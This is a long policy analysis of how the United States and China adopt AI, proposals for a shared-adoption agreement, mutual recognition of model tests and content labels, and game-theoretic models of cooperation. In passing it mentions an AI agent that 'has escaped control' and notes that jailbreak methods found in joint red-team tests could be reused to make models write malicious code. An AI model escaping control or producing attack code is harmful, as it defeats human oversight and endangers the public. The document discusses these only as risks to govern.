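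- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but that executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week.
- The consultancy McKinsey found in mid-2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents across 97 countries worked for an organisation that regularly used AI in at least one function, Benaich reports. More than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.
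- About 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, as Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, shows. That is more than twice the share of firms at the time, partly because a firm with many employees counts only once.

### How much China uses AI

Chinese figures are higher still, but harder to interpret because the best of them counts people rather than businesses. The China Internet Network Information Center found that more than 700 million people, over half the population, used generative AI in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%*. Of these users, 76% used it to get answers to questions and 38% to process text. Much of that could be personal use, which offers little support for Ding's argument about productivity.

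Surveys of Chinese workplaces have found very wide use of AI. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 81% of Chinese companies used AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) in their technology departments, against 69% of companies worldwide. This is one of the few comparisons that use the same question inside and outside China, but it covers only one department and gives no separate figure for the United States. Xinhua also reported a survey by the recruitment platform Zhaopin and several universities in which 97.5% of professionals used AI at least weekly and 47.8% used it daily. These shares are surely well above the national ones, because a survey of professionals leaves out most farm, factory and delivery workers.

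China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, puts AI's "penetration rate" in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) on December 1. The rate has no published definition, so it could mean that 80% of companies have tried a chatbot or that 80% run production with AI. Victor Seow, a Harvard historian who also reviewed Ding's book, asked what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure. He warned that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven and prone to overstatement. Comparing this 80% with the Census Bureau's 25% therefore doesn't show that AI adoption is three times as high in China.

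Many companies have not yet made much profit from AI. Almost half of 205 executives in China said returns from AI were below expectations, and many could not clearly calculate them, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*. In McKinsey's international survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on earnings. The available figures suggest wide and often shallow use in both countries. They don't establish which country is ahead, let alone a gap as wide as the one between A and B.

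### What the two governments are doing about adoption

In its August 2025 guideline for AI Plus (AI+), China's State Council set targets of more than 70% use of "new-generation intelligent terminals and agents" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets have the same weakness as the planning agency's 80% figure, because officials can meet them without showing that anyone's work has improved.

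The practical side of the programme fits Ding's mechanism better. Xinhua reported that China has set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies can test AI on real industrial problems and turn what works into standards for others to copy. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects. If a base works as intended, factories that install a system later avoid many of the costs and mistakes of the first. The planning agency's priorities for 2026 to 2030 include mining, work at heights and disaster response.

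The American plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, relies more on removing obstacles. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes two main adoption measures: safe testing environments where organisations can try AI tools without facing full regulation, and programmes run through the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help particular industries adopt AI faster. The priority sectors include healthcare, energy, agriculture and financial services. In such a testing environment, a hospital could try using AI to help with discharge letters, under supervision, before the regulator had settled every rule.

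Just Security compared this plan with China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of the same month and found the two governments converging on three aims: speeding up adoption at home, spreading their products abroad with open models and government help for exporters, and managing AI's risks without holding back development. The emphasis on adoption was something of a change for both countries. The Biden administration had prioritized scaling frontier models, while Beijing had spent several years restricting its technology companies before it turned to AI for growth.

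The White House plan gives instructions to federal agencies, whereas China's plan came out of a conference in Shanghai and is addressed largely to other countries. AI Plus is therefore a better match for the domestic part of the American plan. Just Security's comparison of how the two countries carry out their programmes is sounder than its comparison of the documents. American programmes depend on many agencies, 50 states and private companies, while Chinese ones depend on local governments that can move quickly but often follow through unevenly.

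The convergence gives the two governments similar problems, such as how to test a medical model or decide who is liable for its mistakes, but they may not want to solve them together. Just Security describes a contest for productivity and market share, and Ding writes of an AI "diffusion race" that the United States is well placed to win. A government could accept his argument about the source of power and still want its rival to adopt AI slowly.

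### If AI can do whole jobs and help install itself

Ding's theory is most open to doubt if AI doesn't spread like earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers so quickly that its own replication becomes the main cause of its diffusion. Electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings, whereas AI reaches most offices through computers they already have. Much of the remaining work is mental: connecting software, rewriting procedures and teaching staff. An agent that could do this work would ease the shortage of skills at the centre of Ding's theory. But it still couldn't accept legal liability, persuade a union to agree to job losses or give itself permission to read patient records. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such limits to keep diffusion slow.

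AI that does whole jobs could also make the frontier decisive for a time. Suppose that A's model can now work unattended and raises output by 50% wherever businesses use it, while B's still needs constant supervision and adds 9%. A gains 10 units at 20% use, and B gains 5.4 at 60% use. But if B obtains a comparable model seven months later and its businesses reach 60% use again just as easily, B gains 30. A's advantage lasts only if B can't get such a model, if A's businesses catch up in adoption before it does, or if the frontier moves fast enough to make B's new model obsolete.

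B would also need enough chips. Employees who each ask a chatbot a few questions a day use relatively little compute, but an agent that replaces an employee may run for hours at a time. The amount of AI labour a country can use would then depend heavily on its compute, and China's chip shortage could hold back even companies that were ready to adopt AI.

Census figures for 2026 show that AI adoption is speeding up. The share of American businesses using AI rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to May 3 and by 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks, more than twice as fast. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in surveys between December and May, no more than 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, but by November 25% were. At the average pace of the past year, half of American businesses would use AI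 by about the end of 2029, or about a year sooner at the summer's pace.

That is quick compared with electric motors, but the comparison overstates AI adoption. A business counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot for help in the past fortnight, whereas a factory that ran on electric motors had already rebuilt much of its equipment. Better models, cheaper products and pressure from competitors could also all have caused the acceleration without any AI installing itself.

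Evidence on the effects of AI fits Ding's slow timetable better. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three, a useful gain but far from replacing whole jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of businesses in a Census supplement said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.0% reported a decrease and 2.3% an increase. But both surveys predate the acceleration that began in May, so they are weaker evidence about the end of the year than about its beginning.

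A more recent sign of AI taking the role of a worker comes from China. In the employment report that Xinhua cited in December, 59.7% of companies had used "digital employees" to some degree, and 13.4% had added them to their formal headcount and set performance targets for them. This suggests that some managers have begun to reorganise around AI instead of handing it to existing staff. It doesn't establish that AI is doing whole jobs at those companies, because a digital employee could be little more than a customer-service chatbot.

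AI also differs from electricity in how easily users can switch suppliers. Using American spending data from Ramp, the St. Louis Fed found that Anthropic's share of paying businesses began growing much faster in early 2026 and had passed OpenAI's by October. A business that already uses AI can evidently change models within months, while a factory could not replace its power system nearly so easily. A lead at the frontier therefore spreads faster to existing users, but wide adoption also becomes more valuable, since a country with many capable users can benefit quickly from the next good model it can obtain.

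AI research could still break the pattern, because a laboratory can use a better model without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Ordinary businesses would clearly depart from Ding's timetable if their measured productivity rose sharply within a year or two of adopting AI, before most had retrained staff or changed how they work.

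## What a shared-adoption agreement would contain

Ding's theory gives each government a reason to spread AI through its own economy, but no reason to help its rival do the same. A shared-adoption agreement would ask for that help as well. It has three parts:

- A common goal. Both governments want wide, safe use of AI at home, in the other country and in the rest of the world.
- Rules for safe use. They agree on how to test products, label AI-made content and report failures, and companies in both countries follow those rules.
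- Some sharing of the means of use. Each side gives the other, or third countries, things that people need in order to use AI, such as models, compute, data, test methods or training. This doesn't have to include the most capable models or the most advanced chips.

Several other arrangements have some of these features without being the same thing.

| Arrangement | Wide use as a common goal | Common rules for safe use | Sharing of the means of use |
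|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adoption | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Race to adopt | No, each side wants to be ahead | No | No |
| Export promotion | No, the aim is market share | Not needed | Only by sale |
| Development aid | For the recipient only | Not needed | From donor to recipient |
| Cooperation on risks alone | No | Only for shared dangers | No, apart from safety information |
| Joint laboratory | Not needed | Inside the laboratory | Yes, including the best model |
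| Agreed slowdown | No | Limits on development | No |

A race to adopt is the easiest to confuse with shared adoption, because in both cases governments push AI into hospitals and factories. If Chinese hospitals doubled their safe use of AI, Washington would count that as a loss in a race to adopt, but as progress towards an agreed goal under shared adoption. The two national plans are closer to a race. The American one has "winning" in its title, and Werbach notes that China's AI+ framework calls AI "a new focus of international competition".

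Cooperation on risks alone requires much less of the United States and China than a shared-adoption agreement would. The two countries could warn each other about an AI agent that has escaped control even if each hoped the other's economy would stagnate. A joint laboratory or an agreed slowdown would change how countries build models, but a country could join either and still have almost no AI in its clinics.

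### The main proposals

Few authors propose the whole model, and most of those who propose a part of it are mainly trying to prevent accidents or keep markets open. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin's 2026 essay for the Asia Society, comes closest to a complete version. Graylin has worked in technology between the two countries for 35 years, and he and the industry analyst Paul Triolo argued against an AI arms race in January 2025. He now suggests that both countries focus on diffusion first and pursue superintelligence together later, when they know more about controlling it. Under his proposal, Washington would narrow its export controls to military uses and weapons of mass harm, regulate American AI laboratories, and encourage them to release better open models.

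Graylin proposed several more measures in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The two governments would run alert lines, so that neither mistook a terrorist attack for an act of the other state, and would tell each other about security holes in their banks and power grids. Machines that synthesise DNA or proteins would block orders that matched a list of dangerous signatures. He also wants a shared laboratory, modelled on the European physics centre CERN, to build one base model that companies could adapt to medicine or business.

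Washington would give up most of the leverage it gets from chip controls and the hope of a lasting lead in AI. Both countries would also give up some secrets, because an intelligence agency that reports a security flaw in a rival's power grid can no longer use it. Graylin addresses his recommendations to the United States and says little about what China would concede, which would make it hard to persuade Congress to accept them. He also puts the gap between the two countries' models at two to three months, but it was clearly wider by the end of 2026.

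It is also unclear how much sharing his first stage involves. He explains the plan through the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch large prey together or small prey alone. Diffusion is the small prey, so if the analogy is taken literally, each country would adopt AI by itself, and sharing would start only with the joint work on superintelligence.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, July 2026) starts from trade. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, expects each country to ban the other's models unless it has some assurance that they are safe. He thinks these bans would be expensive. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and Airbnb reportedly uses one in customer service.

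His alternative is a review of every model before release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A neutral body would write the standards, and authorised auditors would test models and issue certificates. The US government would require cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one. The United States could no longer shut out Chinese models just to protect its own companies, and Chinese developers would have to pass the review before publishing open models on American sites.

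MacCarthy's system is weakest after the download, because users can alter an open-weight model and the certificate covers only the version the auditors tested. People could also get an uncertified model from a site outside American control. The system would probably work better on businesses, which want a certificate to show insurers and customers, than on anyone trying to misuse a model.

Zhang Yue makes a broader proposal in *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, an opinion article published by Yicai Global on November 2, 2026. Zhang would divide AI into "competitive red lines and a cooperation list". Strict restrictions would remain on military AI, attacks on critical infrastructure and advanced chip design. The cooperation list includes safety, basic science, technical standards, intellectual property, energy-efficient computing and global development. The two governments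 would accept each other's standards for watermarks, content labels, privacy and safety tests, and would fund research together.

Zhang asks less of Washington than Graylin does, since the United States could keep its controls on the most advanced chip technology. Each government would still have to stop treating everything related to AI as a national security matter and let in products the other side had tested. But the same model can belong on both sides of the line, since a general model that drafts hospital letters can also write code for an attack. The list would therefore have to sort uses rather than models, and someone would have to check how customers used them.

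A third group of proposals would limit cooperation to shared dangers. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (November 2025), Daniel Castro, vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, separates failures that stay within one country from those that cross borders. Local regulators can deal with a self-driving car crash in Shenzhen or San Francisco, but a model that helps someone design a biological weapon endangers everyone. Castro proposes that researchers share records of such failures and jointly attack advanced models in controlled tests. Each country would keep its own laws and continue to compete on capability.

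Under Castro's plan, each government would give up little except some secrecy about its failures. He writes that the work needs only technical competence and coordination, not trust. That seems too optimistic for the joint tests, because an attacker could use any reliable method the researchers find for making a model produce malicious code. His dividing line also doesn't account for exports, since a faulty medical model is no longer just a domestic problem once a hospital in another country buys it.

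Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, also limits cooperation to AI's risks. She wrote on October 1 in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that America needs to "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with it on those risks. Nine days later, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argued in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that Washington could cooperate without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Their main reason is that an AI-driven cyberattack could spread through software and supply chains that both countries use. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS likewise prefers small steps, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and agreement on what basic terms mean, to a sweeping framework.

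This approach is easier to agree on because neither side has to want the other to prosper. It could also provide the tests and contacts that a wider agreement would need. But even if both governments carried out all of these proposals, AI would be no easier for an ordinary hospital in either country to use.

At the other extreme, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (April 2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, proposes that the two countries build the best model in the world together. A leading laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge, and both governments would put their AI investment into the new laboratory. It would train one base model and then make an American and a Chinese version, each adjusted to its country's politics and values.

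Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing AI to limiting it because a country that gives up frontier models also gives up new medicines and other civilian benefits, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools. A country that shares a model gives up almost nothing, because it still has the model afterwards. Each government could still suspect the other of keeping a better model for itself, so they propose giving the joint laboratory so much talent and compute that neither country could do better alone. That would deter a secret project only if both governments committed most of their resources, and neither could easily be sure that the other had.

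They would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, which is the boldest proposal for sharing what countries need to use AI. America has roughly seven times as much compute as China, so if both countries used the same proportion of their chips for inference, an equal split would give China about 43% of America's inference capacity. No American government is likely to agree to that while it restricts chip sales to China.

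### Where the two countries already agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Jeffrey Ding and colleagues looked for common ground in how governments and companies in the US and China write about AI. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its audience at home.

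Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked each passage about a particular risk or a way of governing AI. They marked 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones, using categories adapted from an archive of AI policy at Georgetown University. Two authors then independently graded the overlap in each category and discussed their differences until they agreed. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material matched, "moderate" meant partial agreement with clear differences, and "weak" meant that the two sides mostly understood or stressed different things.

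| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
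| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and compute; liability; pilots and test beds |

The two countries agree more on the risks of AI than on how to address them. For example, both worry that users know too little about AI systems, but they agree little on what companies should have to disclose. The results also suggest that some subjects on Zhang Yue's list would be easier to agree on than others. Overlap is moderate on watermarks and safety tests, while privacy is the only major risk with weak overlap.

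Testing is the most important of these subjects for a shared-adoption agreement. Both sides want developers to test models before release and to standardise the tests, but they differ greatly on what to test for, which the moderate grade does not reflect. Chinese tests concentrated more on what a model is allowed to say, including on politically sensitive subjects. CAICT, a state-linked Chinese institute, tested whether models would produce content about hazardous chemicals, but grouped this with gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, beyond what that person could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to name a poison but gives good advice on laboratory equipment could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

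Siddiqui and colleagues recommended dividing the subjects among different forums. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would handle reliability and other commercial product safety issues, but not national security. Chinese companies could join the existing industry coalition on content labels or hold separate talks with it. Scholars and scientists would discuss newer subjects, such as using AI to test other AI, in unofficial meetings. This division would suit shared adoption because a dispute about cyberweapons would not have to stop engineers from agreeing on how to test a medical device.

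The study is a better guide to possible subjects than to the chances of a deal. The researchers relied on their own judgement to assign the grades and did not formally measure how consistently they classified passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from executive-branch documents, and the study relies heavily on Biden's order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Some grades are probably out of date. Overlap on pilots and test beds, for example, was weak in 2024, but in 2025 Washington backed safe testing environments for AI tools, and China now has its national pilot bases.

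### How one country could accept the other's tests

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a test that a laboratory in another country has carried out. Suppose a company in Shanghai has built a model that reads chest scans and flags possible lung cancers, and it wants to sell the model to American hospitals. An agreement could work like this:

1. The two countries' medical regulators agree on the test, including the number of scans, the mix of patients and scanners, and the scores a model must reach. They also agree on which laboratories may run it.
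2. An approved laboratory in China runs the model on 10,000 scans that the company has never seen and for which doctors already know the diagnosis.
3. The laboratory reports the scores and records a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the parameters.
4. The American regulator checks that the laboratory is on the approved list and that the fingerprint matches the product. It accepts the scores and examines only what the test left out, such as the English instructions and the handling of patient records.
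5. American hospitals begin to use the model. Each regulator tells the other about serious errors, and either can withdraw its own approval.

The company avoids paying for the same test twice, and patients get a useful product sooner. The American regulator gives up running the main test but still makes the final decision. A more ambitious agreement would require the regulator to accept the Chinese approval as well, which would let Chinese officials decide how much risk American patients should bear.

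Even an honestly run test can be a poor guide to how a model will perform elsewhere. Suppose the model catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients in the Chinese test have cancer, the model flags 900 of them and 900 healthy people, so half its warnings are right. In an American screening programme where only 100 in 10,000 have cancer, it would give 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones. Only about 8% of its warnings would be right, and doctors might soon ignore them. The model's error rates could also rise if American hospitals use different scanners or treat different kinds of patients. The regulators could guard against these problems with a short local trial, though that would use up some of the time and money the agreement was meant to save.

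The two sides may also disagree about who should test the models. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents favoured outside auditors, while Chinese ones treated them as an option for companies that could not test their own models. If the Shanghai company had tested its model itself, the American regulator would probably refuse the result. An independent laboratory would solve that problem only if it kept the scans secret, because a company that obtained them could train its model to recognise the answers.

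The agreement would also need to cover updates, because the fingerprint in step 3 identifies one version and a developer may want to release a better one every few months. Testing every change would leave hospitals stuck with old models, but without any retesting the certificate would soon mean very little. The agreement would need to say which changes are small enough for the company simply to report, and who is responsible when a hospital modifies an open-weight model and the new version misses a cancer. Liability is another subject on which the study found weak overlap.

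A model that only reads scans is easier to assess than one built on a general chatbot that doctors could ask questions. For the chatbot, American authorities might want tests for cyber and biological dangers, and Chinese authorities would care about political content. A good score on lung cancer is no evidence about either. Even if a scan reader passed every step, security officials could keep it out of hospitals for reasons that no medical test covers, such as a fear that it sends patient data abroad. MacCarthy describes American agencies and companies as likely to face wider bans on Chinese models, and notes that China has not approved any American model for use.

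Mutual recognition should therefore start with products that do one job and give answers that doctors or engineers can check. Governments have so far discussed a more modest step. In November 2026 Bessent expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side needs to know how the other tests before accepting its results, but exchanging practices doesn't oblige either side to accept them.

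### Labels for AI-made content

Labels are simpler to recognise than medical tests because the receiving country doesn't have to judge whether a product is safe. An AI company adds a visible notice to a picture or video, or puts a hidden marker in the file. Under mutual recognition, an American video site would read a Chinese company's marker and tell viewers that AI made the clip, and Chinese sites would do the same for American markers. Companies would need a common format and software to read it.

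The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes the labelling rules China already has. The American labels in the study of dialogue topics came from voluntary promises by companies, so an agreement would need either an American law or enough large companies willing to join.

People could still remove many markers by editing or copying a file, and someone who runs an open-weight model could often switch the marking off. Labels are therefore more useful for identifying ordinary AI content from cooperative companies than for catching a determined forger. The governments could also disagree about what the marker contains. Chinese draft laws call for providers to make content traceable, but American companies could reasonably accept a marker that shows only that AI was used and refuse one that identifies the person behind a video.

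### Joint projects in weather, energy and health

The idea of cooperating on AI for public problems predates the current models. Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote that AI for climate change, disaster response and pandemic prevention lagged behind commercial and military uses, and called for investment led by the United States and China. Zhang Yue's list in Yicai Global is similar but includes more basic research. It covers extreme weather, clean energy, energy storage materials, mathematics and astronomy.

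Weather is probably the best place to start, and Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay made a similar suggestion. Each country could contribute past observations, let its researchers train models on the combined data, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The results would arrive within days, and neither government could hide a bad forecast. Both would have to release data they might prefer to keep, though they could exclude anything sensitive. Predicting a flood two days earlier would be good research, but it would count as adoption only if the warning reached local officials who could act on it.

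Energy materials are harder to share because a successful discovery could be worth a great deal. The two sides would have to agree in advance who would own and who could manufacture a new battery material. Zhang recommends discussing patents through the World Intellectual Property Organization, which counted more than 37,000 new families of generative AI patents in 2025, up from about 14,000 in 2023. Patent rules wouldn't end the rivalry between battery makers, so joint research might have to stop well before the product stage.

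Health lies somewhere in between. Hospitals in both countries could test an AI scan reader on their own patients' scans and publish the scores without sending any records abroad. Those scores would also give regulators the evidence they need for mutual recognition. Work on viruses is harder because knowledge that helps design a vaccine can sometimes help design a weapon. Graylin would build some of the safeguards into the machines that make biological material, because designing the material doesn't require a frontier model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is small enough to run on his laptop.

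### Access for poorer countries

An agreement that only made more models available would do little for the Indonesian hospitals in the earlier example. They could already download a Chinese model for free, but they may still lack servers, engineers, good data in local languages, and independent evidence that the model is safe for their patients.

The two governments could divide the work according to what each country has. American companies could offer some of their compute at low cost, and Chinese laboratories could keep publishing open-weight models. Both sides could train local engineers and pay for tests in Indonesian hospitals. A joint certificate would help buyers who can't afford to examine every product. The United Nations is a possible forum. The World Internet Conference notes that the General Assembly has adopted a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and that the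 Secretary-General has reported on voluntary ways to pay for it.

Shared adoption would differ from export promotion because the hospitals would be free to switch suppliers. They could run any certified model on equipment from either country and keep their own data when they changed supplier. If China pays for the hospitals' servers on condition that they run only Chinese models, it gains a customer, and so does the United States if it subsidises computing that works only with American models.

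They would also need some assurance that the service would continue. MacCarthy argues that other countries will hesitate to depend on American models because Washington has shown it can use export controls to withdraw them. An agreement could protect certified medical and other civilian uses from sudden withdrawal, except in the case of a serious safety fault, and require enough notice for a hospital to change models. An open-weight model is already less vulnerable to withdrawal, but a hospital using one still depends on others for updates and new chips.

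Both governments would give up influence they value highly. Graylin already sees Chinese open models becoming the usual basis for national AI projects across the developing world. Even without an agreement, poorer countries can use the competition between the two suppliers to get better terms from each. Common tests and a right to switch would strengthen their position, because a supplier whose customers could leave would have to keep offering them something worthwhile.

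## Whether the incentives favour cooperation

Each of these proposals asks a government to give something up for a benefit that depends on the other side doing the same. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each side expects the other to do. Game theory analyses such decisions by listing each side's choices and what each would get from every combination of them. Here a country can "share", meaning it honours a shared-adoption agreement, or "race", meaning it keeps what it has to itself and tries to get ahead.

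### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China shares, the United States gains most by taking what China offers and giving nothing back. If China races, the United States has to race to avoid falling behind. China reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had shared. Reassurance doesn't help, because each government would race even if it were certain that the other would share.

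In a stag hunt, the game Graylin uses to explain his plan, each side does best by sharing if the other shares and by racing if the other races. Mutual sharing and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. A government races only because it fears that the other will. An agreement to share therefore mainly needs each side to be confident that the other will share too. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need penalties, which no authority can impose on the United States or China.

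*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, January 2026) argues that AI is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating, than to a race. Babic and Wong, who both teach at the University of Hong Kong, define a race as a contest to be first to something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models have the opposite properties, since a developer can shut out users but one person's use of a model hardly limits anyone else's. Babic and Wong think the United States and China could gain more together, by preventing dangerous mistakes and developing commercial products that benefit the public.

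The argument doesn't establish that the game is a stag hunt, which depends on whether a country would rather share with a willing rival than get ahead of it. A country that shares a model still has it, but loses the advantage of being the only country with it. Chips differ from models because two countries can't use the same chip at once.

The incentives to cooperate probably depend on what is being negotiated. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game, in which both sides mainly want to make the same choice. Agreeing on a common format for labelling AI-made content is a good example of a coordination game. On this classification, much of a shared-adoption agreement would be easier to reach than a limit on frontier models.

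### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis supplied much of the theory behind this argument. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt to states that have no authority above them. A hunter who prefers stag may still chase a rabbit because he thinks one of the others is unreliable. If he says so, the others trust him less and are more likely to leave the hunt too.

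States also face a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy that could do so could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Similarly, an AI model that helps American banks find flaws in their software could find similar flaws in Chinese banks' software. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a "technological security dilemma" in trade as well, in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stricter restrictions.

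Jervis thought fear of being exploited was the main cause of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. This favours agreements about using AI over agreements about frontier research. An American regulator that discovers a Chinese laboratory falsified a medical test can withdraw its approval, but the United States might not be able to catch up if it stopped frontier research while China secretly continued.

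Cooperation is also more likely when a breakdown would badly hurt both sides, but only up to a point. If both sides would rather be exploited than see a breakdown, the game becomes Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it won't back down. Jervis warned that a very valuable partnership also tempts each side to do this, by threatening to leave unless it gets more.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

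The following payoffs are invented for illustration. In each cell, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China shares | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States shares | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that China shares. Sharing gives the United States 5*p* on average, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Sharing is therefore better only if *p* is above 0.5.

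So far each country cares only about its own payoff. Suppose that each now subtracts *k* times what its rival gets. At *k* = 0 it ignores the rival's gains, and at *k* = 1 a gain for the rival hurts as much as an equal gain of its own helps. The comparison becomes:

- sharing: *p*(5 − 5*k*) − (1 − *p*)3*k*
- racing: 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(2 − 2*k*)

Sharing is better when *p* is greater than (2 + *k*)/(4 − 4*k*).

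| *k* | Both share | Lone racer | Lone sharer | Both race | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.8 | None is enough |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | None is enough |

Above *k* = 0.4, a country prefers racing alone to sharing together, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At *k* = 1, both countries value sharing together as much as racing together, so there is no joint gain from cooperating. Two people who agree on what AI would do for each economy could therefore still disagree about whether cooperation is possible, if they assume different values of *k*.

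*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a formula of the same form, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's. It concludes that competing countries will cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula counts only capability, so a country that slows down scores worse even if the coefficient is zero. That conclusion depends on leaving accident risk out of the payoffs.

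The risk of disaster from unsafe development can change the incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely score 59 points each, while two who never do score 68 each if nothing goes wrong. Once the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%, both would do better if both developed safely, although the unsafe choice still scores more in each round. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, given the risks, countries should prefer joint restraint even to racing alone, which makes the game a stag hunt.

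### The debate about relative gains

International relations scholars have debated the equivalent of *k* since the 1980s under the name of relative gains, meaning what one side gains compared with its rival. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view that states fear a partner gaining more than they do because the partner may later use that advantage against them. He cited Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states must ask who will gain more, not whether both will gain.

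Suppose sharing would give China 7 instead of 5, perhaps because it is short of compute, while the United States still gets 5. The United States would then prefer to race alone if its *k* were above 0.29. If China gave the United States 1 point, so that each got 6, that threshold would rise to 0.5. Grieco gives an example of such a transfer: Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank, partly to attract Norway into a proposed economic arrangement.

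In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) found problems in Grieco's mathematics. Grieco multiplies a coefficient by the gap between the two payoffs, and the limit of 0.4 in the worked example corresponds to two-thirds on his scale. Lieshout imagined a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. Under Grieco's stated rule, the first state would refuse because its partner gains more, but with a coefficient of 0.7 his formula gives it a small net benefit (25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5). Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state may accept a very unequal alliance if it would otherwise face destruction.

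Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", which suggests that they fear falling behind more than they enjoy being ahead. In the worked example, if a country minds only gaps in its rival's favour, sharing together is still worth 5 and racing alone is still worth 3, so the game remains a stag hunt however strong the fear. With a coefficient of two-thirds, the country needs a 67% probability that its rival will share, instead of the 100% it would need if it valued its own lead equally. A government that wants to avoid dependence can therefore cooperate in some situations where the pursuit of dominance would rule it out.

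Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less if the game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still as the number of states grows. The worked example only partly supports him. With a *k* of 0.2, the game is still a stag hunt, but the trust needed for cooperation rises from 50% to 69%.

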